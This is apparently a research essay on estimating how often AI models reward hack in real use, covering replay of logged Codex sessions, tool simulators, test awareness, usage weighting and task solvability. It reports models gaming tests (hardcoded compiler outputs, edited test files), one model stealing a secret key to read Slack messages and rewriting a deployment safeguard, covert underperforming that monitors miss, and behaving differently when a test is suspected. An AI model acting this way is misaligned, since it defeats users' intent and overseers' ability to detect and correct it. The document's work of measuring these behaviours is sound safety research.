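These results suggest that researchers cannot use one standard correction to adjust test-suite rates for models recognising that they are being tested, because the size and direction of the bias depend on the purpose each model infers for the test. Researchers also cannot assume that the rate of misbehaviour in an obvious test is a lower bound on the rate in real use.

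Replay avoids much of this difficulty because it only requires the model to suspect a test about as often in replay as in real use. Suppose that a model hacks on 0.1% of the turns it takes for a test and 0.5% of other turns. If it suspects a test on 5.1% of replayed turns and 5.4% of real turns, its overall hacking rate is about 0.48% in both. In a test suite where the model recognised every task as a test, the measured rate would be 0.1%.

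This match may not last as models improve, and it was already weaker when OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of replayed sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra and not from the replay. To test whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI removed every task on which either model's reasoning had shown it. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than Sol on the full set of tasks and about 57% fewer on the remaining ones. This rules out awareness that appeared in the models' written reasoning as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out awareness that didn't appear there.

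## Replaying tasks that depend on files, tools and other outside state

In a chat, the logged conversation usually contains most of what a new model needs to write the next reply. Agents also depend on things outside the conversation. Suppose a programmer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find out why a nightly job kept failing and to get its tests passing again. The log contains the request but not the code, the error messages or the job's database. A month later, the programmer may have fixed the bug, the server may have deleted the error messages, and the agent may have lost access to the database. A new model given the same request would then face a different task, possibly with nothing left to fix.

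Coding agents often work towards an explicit check, such as a set of tests, and can edit the files that the check depends on. A person who hands over a long job may also look only at the final report and the test results. If researchers replay only chats, they leave out many of the tasks with the most opportunities to reward hack.

Williams and colleagues point out that connecting the new model to the live systems could cause the harms that the replay is meant to forecast, since an untested model might leak sensitive information or make damaging changes. Reconstructing every outside system exactly is often infeasible, so their solution is to reconstruct what they can and have another language model imitate the rest.

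### How the tool simulator works

Whenever the new model issues a command, the tool simulator, a second language model, returns what the real tool would plausibly have returned. Without more information, the simulator would have to invent the contents of every file, so Williams and colleagues gave it four aids.

The first is a copy of the codebase at the time of the request, including files that the programmer had not yet added to version control. The simulator can run commands in this copy, inside an isolated environment. If the new model opens the nightly job's settings or runs its tests, the simulator can return the actual contents or test results.

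The second aid is the record of the original session. If the older model requested last night's errors from the log server and the new model makes the same request, the simulator can return the same response. It can also adapt that response if the request is slightly different. The record also preserves temporary faults, such as a server that did not respond. These matter because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

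The other two aids help when the new model does something the older one never tried. The simulator can search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like. It also has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

With read-only access, the simulator has to make up the result whenever the model changes something, such as by restarting a job or deleting a table. The record still shows the attempt, which is enough to label many kinds of misbehaviour, but everything the model does next depends on the made-up result.

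Such inventions could raise or lower the estimated rate of reward hacking. If the simulator reports success too readily, the new model never meets the obstacle that might have led it to take a shortcut. If the simulator returns errors that the real service would not have, it may make an honest solution impossible, and the model may fake one. The original record also helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, so the simulation is probably least reliable for the models that differ most from their predecessors.

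### The test on 120,000 Codex sessions

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex sessions between OpenAI employees and GPT-5.4. They replayed the final turn of each session with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 imitated the tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, and had to pick the real ending over the simulated one. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the simulated ending, which should be about 50% if the judge cannot tell the two apart.

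The win rate rose from 11.6% without the aids to 49.5% with all four. Each aid that the researchers tested separately raised the rate, and the gains appeared to add up.

A simple model shows how large this improvement is. If the judge recognises the simulation in a share *d* of pairs and guesses in the rest, then

win rate = (1 − *d*) / 2.

A win rate of 11.6% then means the judge recognised the simulation in about 77% of pairs, and a rate of 49.5% means it did so in about 1%.

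However, this result depends on the judge, and a different or stronger one might detect flaws that this one missed. GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and judged the results, so it may have missed mistakes that it would make itself. The researchers also revised the simulator and judge prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulation more convincing and the judge stricter.

A simulation can look real and still give the wrong rate. If it falsely reports that all tests passed, the report looks just like a true one but changes what the model does next. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions tests the simulation's accuracy better than judging whether it looks real, because the real rates are already known. OpenAI reports that the simulated misalignment rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is encouraging, but the error bars for rare behaviours are wide and could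 hide a large proportional error. The same simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Which sessions the simulator can replay

The 120,000 sessions were a uniform sample of the sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. Other sessions had no chance of being included.

The missing sessions are unlikely to be a random subset. They probably include work on remote machines, jobs that span several codebases, and tasks with data too large or too sensitive to store. The eligible sessions therefore probably overrepresent self-contained programming, where the agent can run the tests immediately.

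It is hard to say how leaving out sessions that depend on outside state affects the measured reward hacking rate. In self-contained programming tasks, an agent can alter test files or copy expected answers. A session that depends on a remote training run or a deployed service may have no test to alter, but the user may have to rely on the agent's own account, which makes a false report easier. Suppose that 60% of sessions are eligible and the model hacks in 1% of them. The rate for all sessions is 1.8% if the model hacks in 3% of the ineligible sessions, and 0.68% if it hacks in 0.2% of them.

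Developers can partly check for this problem without a simulator. They have records of what the existing model did both in sessions that can be replayed and in sessions that cannot, so they can use the same judge to label both sets. If the existing model hacked twice as often in the sessions that cannot be replayed, a forecast for the new model based only on replayable sessions is probably too low.

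### Fewer severe flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the simulator before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' Codex sessions, once with Astra and once with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A task was eligible if its conversation and workspace could be recovered and it included at least one tool call. Each model wrote a new final turn for every task, using the production version of the Codex software. A monitor then assigned each turn a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4.

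Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received a flag at that level.

The ratio is 34/73, or 0.47. If the flags are independent of each other, an approximate 95% range for the ratio is

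0.47 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73)) ≈ 0.31 to 0.70.

The data are therefore compatible with a fall of 30% to 69%. Although the sample is large, the precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the 107 flags.

Both models received the same tasks, so this range should be narrower if some tasks produced a flag for both. With 10 such tasks, for example, it would be 0.32 to 0.67. The range should be wider if flags cluster by user or project. If one team's deployment script leads a model into the same violation in eight tasks, these are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. If clustering doubled the variance of the estimate (on the logarithmic scale), the range would be 0.26 to 0.83. The variance would have to be about 3.5 times its original value before the range included no change.

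OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it released later the same month.

| New model | Tasks | Severe flags for the new model | Severe flags for GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio | 95% range if flags are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 | 73 | 0.47 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 | 66 | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.94 |

The evidence for GPT-6 Sol is much weaker, because its range would include no change if the variance were about 40% higher. The two rows also do not independently confirm each other, because their sets of tasks probably overlap.

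None of this directly measures reward hacking. OpenAI describes four of Astra's severe cases. In all four, the model pursued what the user had asked for by means the user had not approved. In one, the user wanted to know why people were receiving duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version of the code, and Astra rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception. These are serious violations, but they differ from making unfinished work look finished.

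Reward hacking appears among the milder flags (severity 1 or 2), which are much more common than the severe ones. Astra received these milder flags on 13.62% of tasks (roughly 7,400) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.46% (roughly 10,600). OpenAI reports that flags for reward hacking, deception and concealed uncertainty fell, while flags for searching for credentials rose. With thousands of flags, chance is a much smaller concern than for the severe cases, and the main question is whether the monitor labels both models equally well.

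### Whether fewer flags mean less misbehaviour

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the fall in severe flags as evidence that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. It also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. This weakens the comparison, because OpenAI identified misalignment in the Codex tasks by judging that reasoning. The fall could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

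The size of this effect depends on how much of each model's misbehaviour the monitor catches. If it catches 80% of severe actions by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 60% of those by Astra, the true ratio would be 0.47 × 80/60, or 0.63. The two models would have the same true rate of severe actions only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra were just under half its catch rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A gap this large seems unlikely for severe actions, since OpenAI finds that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. It is more plausible for subtler behaviour. When a model hands in poor work, its actions alone may not show whether it made a mistake or deliberately held back. Some reward hacking is easy to see, such as an edited test file, but a false claim to have checked something carefully can be very hard to tell from an error. This objection therefore applies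 more to the milder flags, which include reward hacking, than to the severe ones.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, describes Astra as very hard to monitor or control. It quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably fail to catch the model covertly underperforming. It also quotes Marcus Williams, first author of the deployment simulation study, who says he is very worried that Astra does this on safety-related tasks. If he is right, the monitor may have passed some dishonest work as honest.

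OpenAI replies that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. This is a reasonable defence, since the Codex tasks were ordinary requests from employees, but Astra's reasoning also became less revealing in the company's standard evaluations. OpenAI also argues that the model's underlying alignment is the main protection against harm, with monitoring as an extra layer. That may be a sound approach to safety, but the measurement problem remains because the evidence of better alignment here consists of flags from a monitor.

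Another objection is that Astra may have recognised the replay as a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra often mentioned being evaluated (in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest). The objection is weaker for the replayed Codex tasks, where the fall in severe flags remained after OpenAI removed the tasks with signs of such awareness.

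OpenAI considers the realism win rate more informative on this point. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. By the simple model above, it recognised the simulation in about 15% of pairs. However, Astra is the more capable model and might have noticed signs that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations. OpenAI now states that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that the Codex results mainly indicate risk inside the company, since outside customers use the agent differently. The comparison is fairly good evidence that Astra takes fewer severe unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own replayable coding tasks, but much weaker evidence of how often either model reward hacks for customers.

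### Anthropic's test of realistic surroundings

OpenAI changed the model and tried to keep everything else the same. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead kept the model and the type of task the same and made the surroundings more realistic, to see whether this changed how often the model reward hacked.

The researchers used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, sets up a situation to test how another model behaves. By default, the auditor invents the system prompt, tools and code, which often contain signs that the situation is a test. The researchers gave the auditor a collection of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. For example, the auditor could build a task about faulty plotting code around a real bug in Matplotlib, a widely used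 plotting library.

In each of five scenarios, the auditor gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a debugging task with a test that no honest solution could pass, and told it not to change the tests. The researchers ran each scenario 10 times, for 50 audits per condition. A judge then compared each audit with real coding sessions and tried to pick out the audit.

The real materials raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reward hacking rate did not change significantly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for frequent reward hacking, the rate rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

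These win rates are not comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI's judge compared two versions of the same task, so it had to rely on differences in the work and the tool output. Anthropic's judge compared sessions about unrelated tasks, so the task itself could reveal the audit. For example, an impossible test with a warning not to change it may look suspicious even in a real codebase.

Kissane and colleagues found a clearer case of this in a scenario where the model learns of plans to shut it down and has a chance to prevent them. With real materials, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Sampling requests from logs avoids part of this problem because real users made the requests. A judge can still mistake an unusual real request for a test.

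### Realism and task mix

The Anthropic experiment was too small to show that realism has little effect on reward hacking. If the model hacked in about half of the audits, a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points between two groups of 50 would not be statistically significant. The 50 audits also came from only five scenarios, which makes the comparison even less precise. Even the improved audits were still clearly distinguishable from real sessions, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't in a test.

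Changes to the task, by contrast, have had large effects on model behavior. OpenAI reports that AISI tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges, with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), a reduction by a factor of about 30. Neither figure is an estimate for real use, because everything in these tests was simulated and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. Changing the task also affected o3, whose rate of reward hacking rose on Thaman's harder task variants.

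On this evidence, published rates probably vary more because of which tasks were chosen than because of how realistic the tests look. An audit that uses only impossible tests will overrepresent them compared with real use, even if its code is authentic.

A simulated environment can look real but work differently from the original. OpenAI's chat simulation missed most of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking because of faults in the environment, even though the replayed conversations looked real to a judge. In agent work, a missing file or a wrong permission can make a solvable task impossible. Researchers with limited time should therefore first draw the tasks from real use, then make sure the tests, files and permissions work as they did originally, and only then remove the remaining signs of a simulation.

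## Grouping tasks by type and weighting each group by its share of use

Few people outside the AI companies can draw tasks from usage logs. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outsiders can use either the analyses that the labs publish or public datasets, which skew towards casual use. The published analyses contain no tasks to replay, but they often give each task type's share of use. Researchers can apply those shares to existing tasks, such as those in public benchmarks. They sort the tasks into types, measure the hacking rate in each type and average the rates, weighting each by its type's share of use. Survey statisticians call this *post-stratification* because they sort the sample into strata after choosing it.

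Statisticians normally use this weighting to correct a random sample that came out slightly unbalanced. OpenAI does this in Signals, its regular release of statistics on ChatGPT use. It weights each sampled message so that every day's share of the sample matches that day's share of the month's traffic, and no weight exceeds 1.5. Benchmark tasks usually need much larger corrections. Weighting also can't correct for whatever is unusual about the tasks within a type, because it changes only the mix of types.

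### Differences between task types in BaitBench

Weighting by type changes the result only if the hacking rate differs between types. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found very large differences in hacking rate between tasks that look much alike. They gave seven agents tables of data and asked them to write programs that predict one column from the others. The agents could see their score on a public test set, and the researchers also scored each solution on a hidden one. Every task contained a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on the hidden set.

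In the entity-overlap tasks, many rows come from the same source, such as a device, and each source has its own offset that can't be predicted from the other columns. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up a source's earlier values instead of learning a general rule. Agents hacked in 82.5% of these runs. In the near-duplicate tasks, each public test row has close copies in the training data with the same answer, and agents hacked in 72.5% of runs. In the third family, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can only report that there is no signal. Agents hacked in 16.3% of those runs.

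The headline rate of 57.1% is the plain average of these three figures because the researchers ran each family equally often. Without the no-signal family, it would be 77.5%. If four fifths of real tasks of this kind had no signal and each of the other two families made up a tenth, the weighted rate would be 28.5%.

Rates varied more by task type than by agent. Agents' rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Kimi logged no experiments in more than half its runs. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the range was 46.8% to 76.5%. That is a spread of 30 percentage points, compared with 66 between the task families.

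Part of the gap between families comes from the labelling rule. In the no-signal tasks, agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between candidate solutions, but the judges did not count this unless it shaped the submitted solution. The two judges also disagreed most on this family, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%, though even the higher rate is far below those for the other two families.

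### What the weights should count

Suppose a model hacks on 0.1% of advice and writing tasks, 0.2% of requests for information, 1% of coding tasks and 6% of long agent tasks. The overall rate then depends on the unit used to measure each group's share of use.

| Task type | Hacking rate | Share of conversations | Share of compute | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and writing | 0.1% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
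| Information | 0.2% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Coding | 1% | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Long agent tasks | 6% | 3% | 40% | 25% |
| Overall rate | | 0.41% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

The first total, 0.41%, is the chance that a conversation picked at random contains a hack. It is useful to a company that wants to know how often its users encounter hacks. The compute-weighted total estimates the share of compute that goes into hacked tasks, assuming that they use about as much compute as other tasks of their type. Long agent tasks contribute 44% of the first total and 89% of the compute-weighted total, so an error in their measured rate affects the compute-weighted total much more. Equal weights don't reflect how people use AI, but they are common in benchmarks, including BaitBench, because they require no usage data.

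The gap between these shares is just as wide in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of ChatGPT and Codex. Fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens (small units of text) on those plans. In organisations, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

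Averaging over users gives a different result again. Codex produced 26.8% of output tokens for the average engineer at a customer organisation, but 88.3% for all those engineers combined. The average is lower because many engineers had not used Codex at all, and each of them counts as much as a colleague who runs agents all day.

Tokens are also only a rough measure of compute, since a large model takes more compute to produce each token than a small one. But they do show that some tasks are much larger than others. In work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

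A company deciding where to spend money on prevention may care more about consequences. Suppose a hack wastes five minutes of the user's time in an advice or information task, an hour in a coding task and ten hours in a long agent task. With the rates and conversation shares above, 100,000 conversations would contain 410 hacks and waste about 1,930 hours, of which 1,800 come from agent tasks. These times are guesses, and a single piece of harmful medical advice could outweigh many wasted hours. If researchers publish the rate for each type, readers can apply their own estimates of harm.

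### Published shares of use

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish shares of use by task type. Anthropic's latest figures come from the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index. OpenAI's come from version 3.0 of Signals, released in October 2026, which uses the same classification prompts as OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the OpenAI files, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports the share of messages that seek information.

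| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation, sorted by its main output | Message, sorted by topic |
| Products | Claude chat and Cowork, an agent for office work | ChatGPT on personal plans |
| Largest types | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Practical guidance 28.1%, writing 21.4%, information about 20% |
| Code and technical work | About a sixth | 4.6%, including mathematics and data analysis |
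| Not in these shares | Claude Code and direct use through the programming interface | Enterprise accounts, Codex, under-18s, deleted accounts and users who opted out of training |

Neither column includes the company's main coding agent, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. These gaps could change an estimate a lot. Under the invented hacking rates above, if 4.6% of requests are coding, 20% are information and the rest have the same hacking rate as advice, the overall rate is 0.16%, compared with 0.41% when long agent tasks make up 3% of conversations. The lower figure might be right for personal ChatGPT plans, but it would be far too low for OpenAI's customers as a whole.

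The unit used to measure share of use also affects the weights. According to Anthropic, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Weighting by messages would give the chat or Cowork conversation about 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session, even though each produces one article.

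Changes in the categories can look like changes in use. The Decoder reported that coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. Code made up only about a sixth of conversations in the June edition, but this doesn't show that coding fell by half, because that edition uses a new classifier of outputs and leaves Claude Code out of the total. Similarly, Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that OpenAI restated its figures for earlier months. In the restated Signals series, non-work use of ChatGPT rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the September figure with OpenAI's 2025 study, which put non-work use above 70% in June 2025, would wrongly suggest a decline.

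Some changes in use are real and fast. The share of Claude conversations that are personal rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic also found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Weights should therefore cover whole weeks and come from the same months as the rate being estimated.

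### Raking when only separate totals are known

Post-stratification by two characteristics at once, such as topic and length, requires the share of use for every combination, but publishers often release only the totals for each characteristic. The first version of Signals gave the topics of work and non-work messages, and whether users were asking for information, asking ChatGPT to do something or expressing a feeling. It did not break down each topic by these purposes, so readers could not tell how many technical messages were requests for finished code and how many were requests for an explanation. This matters for reward hacking because a request for code is more likely to come with tests.

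*Raking* produces weights from separate totals. Researchers scale the test set's weights to match the first set of totals, then rescale them to match the second. The second step disturbs the first match, so they repeat both steps until neither changes the weights much.

Suppose we know that 10% of real tasks are coding and 20% are long, but not how many are both. A test suite has 400 tasks: 50 short and 150 long coding tasks, and 150 short and 50 long tasks of other kinds.

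| Group | Share of test suite | After matching topic | After matching length | After repeating until stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, short | 12.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Coding, long | 37.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Other, short | 37.5% | 67.5% | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| Other, long | 12.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |

If the model hacks on 6% of long coding tasks and 0.2% of everything else, the raked estimate is 0.56%. The final weights match both totals, but the 6.2% weight on long coding tasks partly reflects how the suite was built. Raking keeps the association between topic and length in the test tasks, and the designers happened to make most coding tasks long. If they had written 100 tasks of each kind, raking would have put long coding tasks at 2% of use, and the estimate would have been 0.32%.

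The two totals are compatible with any share of long coding tasks from 0% to 10%, and so with any overall rate from 0.20% to 0.78%. Researchers who use raking should report this range, or find even a small sample of real tasks that shows how often the two characteristics occur together.

### Whether the test tasks resemble the real ones

With correct shares and rates, the weighted average is simple arithmetic. It describes real use if the following premises hold:

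- The same rule sorts the test tasks and the real tasks into types.
- The shares come from the users, products and months that the rate is meant to describe.
- Within each type, test tasks offer the same openings for hacking as real tasks, equally often, and are about as hard.
- The model treats a test task as it would treat the same task from a real user.

Together, the last two premises mean that the model must hack the test tasks in a group as often as the real tasks in that group. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel, but researchers can't count on that. The last premise is doubtful for most benchmarks because models often recognise test suites, as OpenAI's work on replay showed. The premise about openings is also doubtful, as coding shows.

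Benchmark coding tasks come with tests to score the answer, and in many benchmarks the agent can see or run at least some of those tests. Real coding requests often come without any. Johnston and colleagues found that people also use Codex to understand existing systems, set up software, manage repositories and write documentation. They cite research on real coding sessions that found users often correct the agent and their work often differs from benchmark-style tests.

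Suppose a model hacks on 1% of coding tasks with visible tests, and a benchmark contains only such tasks. The benchmark would measure a rate of 1%, but perhaps only 30% of real coding requests have visible tests. If the model hacks on 0.2% of the others, its true rate for coding is 0.44%, and the overall rate in the first example falls from 0.41% to 0.34%. But when there are no tests, the model may instead falsely claim that its code works. If it does this on 3% of those requests, the rate for coding is 2.4% and the overall rate is 0.58%. Because every task in the benchmark has tests, its results cannot show which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

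The obvious fix is to split coding requests into those with tests and those without, and measure each group separately. Weighting the results requires each group's share of real requests, which neither Signals nor the Economic Index provides. A developer could estimate the shares by labelling a random sample of logged requests, without replaying them. A sample of 300 would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Coding requests could also be split by whether an honest solution exists, which is probably a more important division.

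Published categories rarely separate tasks that have a gameable check from tasks that don't, because economists designed them to study work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests into 165 activities, but a more detailed list doesn't help much if each activity still includes both kinds of task.

Reward hacking rates can vary widely even within a narrow category. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran small experiments in which agents trained language models, work that any usage survey would probably put in one group. In a setup with a fixed scientific procedure and detailed instructions, none of the five agents they first tried cheated. In a looser setup, they removed four rules, including one against training on the test data, and the agent cheated in 4 of 5 runs. These are very few runs, and the two setups differed in several ways. In BaitBench,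 agents hacked in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data and 47.9% of runs with 100,000 rows.

The same type of task can also differ between products. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that difference is because people delegate more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest is because they bring different tasks. A rate measured on scripts that Claude writes in chat may therefore be wrong for scripts it writes in Claude Code.

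Long agent tasks are probably the hardest group to represent, because their content is changing quickly. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of individual Codex users in December 2025 sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and that 25.6% did by May 2026. Since models tend to hack more as honest work gets harder, a rate measured on agent tasks from December 2025 could be too low even if the group's share of use is up to date. A rate measured only on opening requests may be too high, because it leaves out the many smaller requests that follow. The first message in a Codex session is more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour.

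### Empty groups and very large weights

A test suite may contain no tasks of a type that people use. Images and other media account for 8.8% of ChatGPT requests, but a suite of text and coding tasks cannot be used to measure the rate of reward hacking on them. Leaving the type out and rescaling the other shares assumes that its rate equals the average of the rest. Merging it with a similar type assumes that the two have the same rate, which is easier to defend if they offer similar opportunities to reward hack. Researchers can also give a range. If the rate for media requests is between 0% and 1%, these requests add between 0 and 0.088 percentage points to the total.

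Raking can't correct for a group with no tasks in the suite, because it multiplies existing weights and that group's weight is zero. If a suite has no long writing tasks, for example, raking moves their share of use to other groups.

Groups can also be missing from the usage data. To protect privacy, OpenAI suppresses any cell in Signals with 100 or fewer weighted requests. In a breakdown of the full monthly sample of one million, such a cell makes up at most 0.01% of use. Even if the model hacked on every request in it, the cell would add at most 10 cases per 100,000 requests. This is small compared with an overall rate of 0.41%, or 410 per 100,000, but it could exceed the total rate of a rare behaviour.

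Nearly empty groups cause more trouble in practice because each of their tasks gets a very large weight. Suppose a suite of 1,000 tasks contains 20 advice and writing tasks, 30 information tasks, 650 coding tasks and 300 long agent tasks. Advice and writing make up 2% of the suite but 60% of conversations, so each of those tasks has a weight of 30. Each long agent task has a weight of 0.1.

At a true rate of 0.1%, there is a 98% chance that the model hacks none of the 20 advice tasks. If the other groups show their true rates, the estimate is then 0.35%. A single hack among the 20 raises it to 3.35%. A standard approximation gives the number of equally weighted tasks that would be as informative as the weighted sample:

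effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here it is about 50, so the weighting has used up most of the information in the 1,000 tasks.

*Trimming* caps the weights to limit how much any one task can affect the estimate. With a cap of 10, and the shares rescaled to sum to 1, advice and writing count for 33% of the total instead of 60%. The effective sample size rises to about 88, and one hack among the 20 advice tasks adds 1.7 percentage points instead of 3. However, the expected estimate rises from 0.41% to 0.62%, because trimming moves the weights back towards the mix in the test suite. Suites built to study reward hacking contain many tasks that invite it, so trimming will usually make the estimate too high. Researchers who trim should publish both the trimmed and untrimmed estimates.

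Adding tasks to the group that has few of them avoids this trade-off. Advice and writing tasks are short and take little compute to run. With 200 of them instead of 20, one hack would add 0.3 percentage points to the overall estimate.

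## Separating tasks that can be solved honestly from those that cannot

Two coding requests can look alike in a usage log, with the same language, length and number of tests, even though only one can be solved honestly. Models usually reward hack more often when they can't succeed honestly, so the rate of reward hacking in real use depends heavily on the share of requests that have no honest solution.

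### What makes a task solvable

A task is *solvable* for a model if the model can do what the user wanted and pass the check using only means the user would accept. Models vary from run to run, so solvability is the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. To divide tasks into solvable and unsolvable, researchers have to choose a cut-off, such as one success in 20 honest attempts.

Honest attempts can fail for four reasons. The examples below return to the programmer who wants a date-conversion function and supplies five tests.

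| Reason | Example | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible for anyone | No record of one calendar's rules survives | Report that the rules are lost |
| Too hard for this model | An expert could work out the rules from old documents, but the model can't | Hand over partial work and explain what is missing |
| Ambiguously specified | Two conventions exist, the request names neither, and the tests accept only one | Ask, or choose one and say so |
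| Solvable but wrongly checked | One test expects the wrong date | Write the correct function and report the faulty test |

The model can do everything the programmer wanted and still fail the faulty test. All four cases look the same in a log that records only test results.

Some researchers define solvability without reference to a particular model. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, classifies each task as feasible or infeasible before any agent attempts it, based on the permissions, information and resources it provides. To count as feasible, a task needs a demonstrated solution, and a weak agent's failure doesn't make it infeasible. This definition separates impossible tasks from possible ones, but it groups tasks that are too hard for the model with tasks that are easy for it, and those two groups may have very different hacking rates.

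Whether a task can be solved also depends on the tools available to the agent. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make ordinary tasks infeasible without changing the request. Several agents attempt each task, and the researchers remove every tool that all the successful runs used. This can mislabel a task as infeasible if it can still be solved without those tools. For example, if 80% of successful runs use a tool, there is about a 51% chance that all of three successful runs will use it, which would make it look essential.

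### Why failure makes a shortcut more attractive

Let *s* be the chance that an honest attempt passes the check and *q* the chance that a shortcut does. Taking the shortcut raises the chance of passing by *q* − *s*. If *q* is 90%, a model that would succeed honestly 85% of the time gains 5 percentage points, and a model that can't succeed honestly gains 90 points. A model may still take a shortcut on an easy task to save effort, or avoid one on an impossible task because of the risk of detection.

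Training can produce the same pattern without any calculation by the model. In reinforcement learning, developers often have a model attempt a task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above average. Honest attempts are among those that score well if the model can solve the task, but if it can't, only hacks pass, so training reinforces hacking.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how much reward hacking can raise a score. A coding agent wrote successive versions of a C compiler, and a search program favoured versions that passed more of the visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. A later version only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The search program selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible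 tests and none of the hidden ones.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracks an internal signal of how badly a task is going and finds that the signal rises before a model hacks. The paper interprets the signal as pressure that builds during a run and makes cheating more likely, without a fixed threshold that triggers it. The finding also held for a model on possible tasks, but that test included only five hacking runs.

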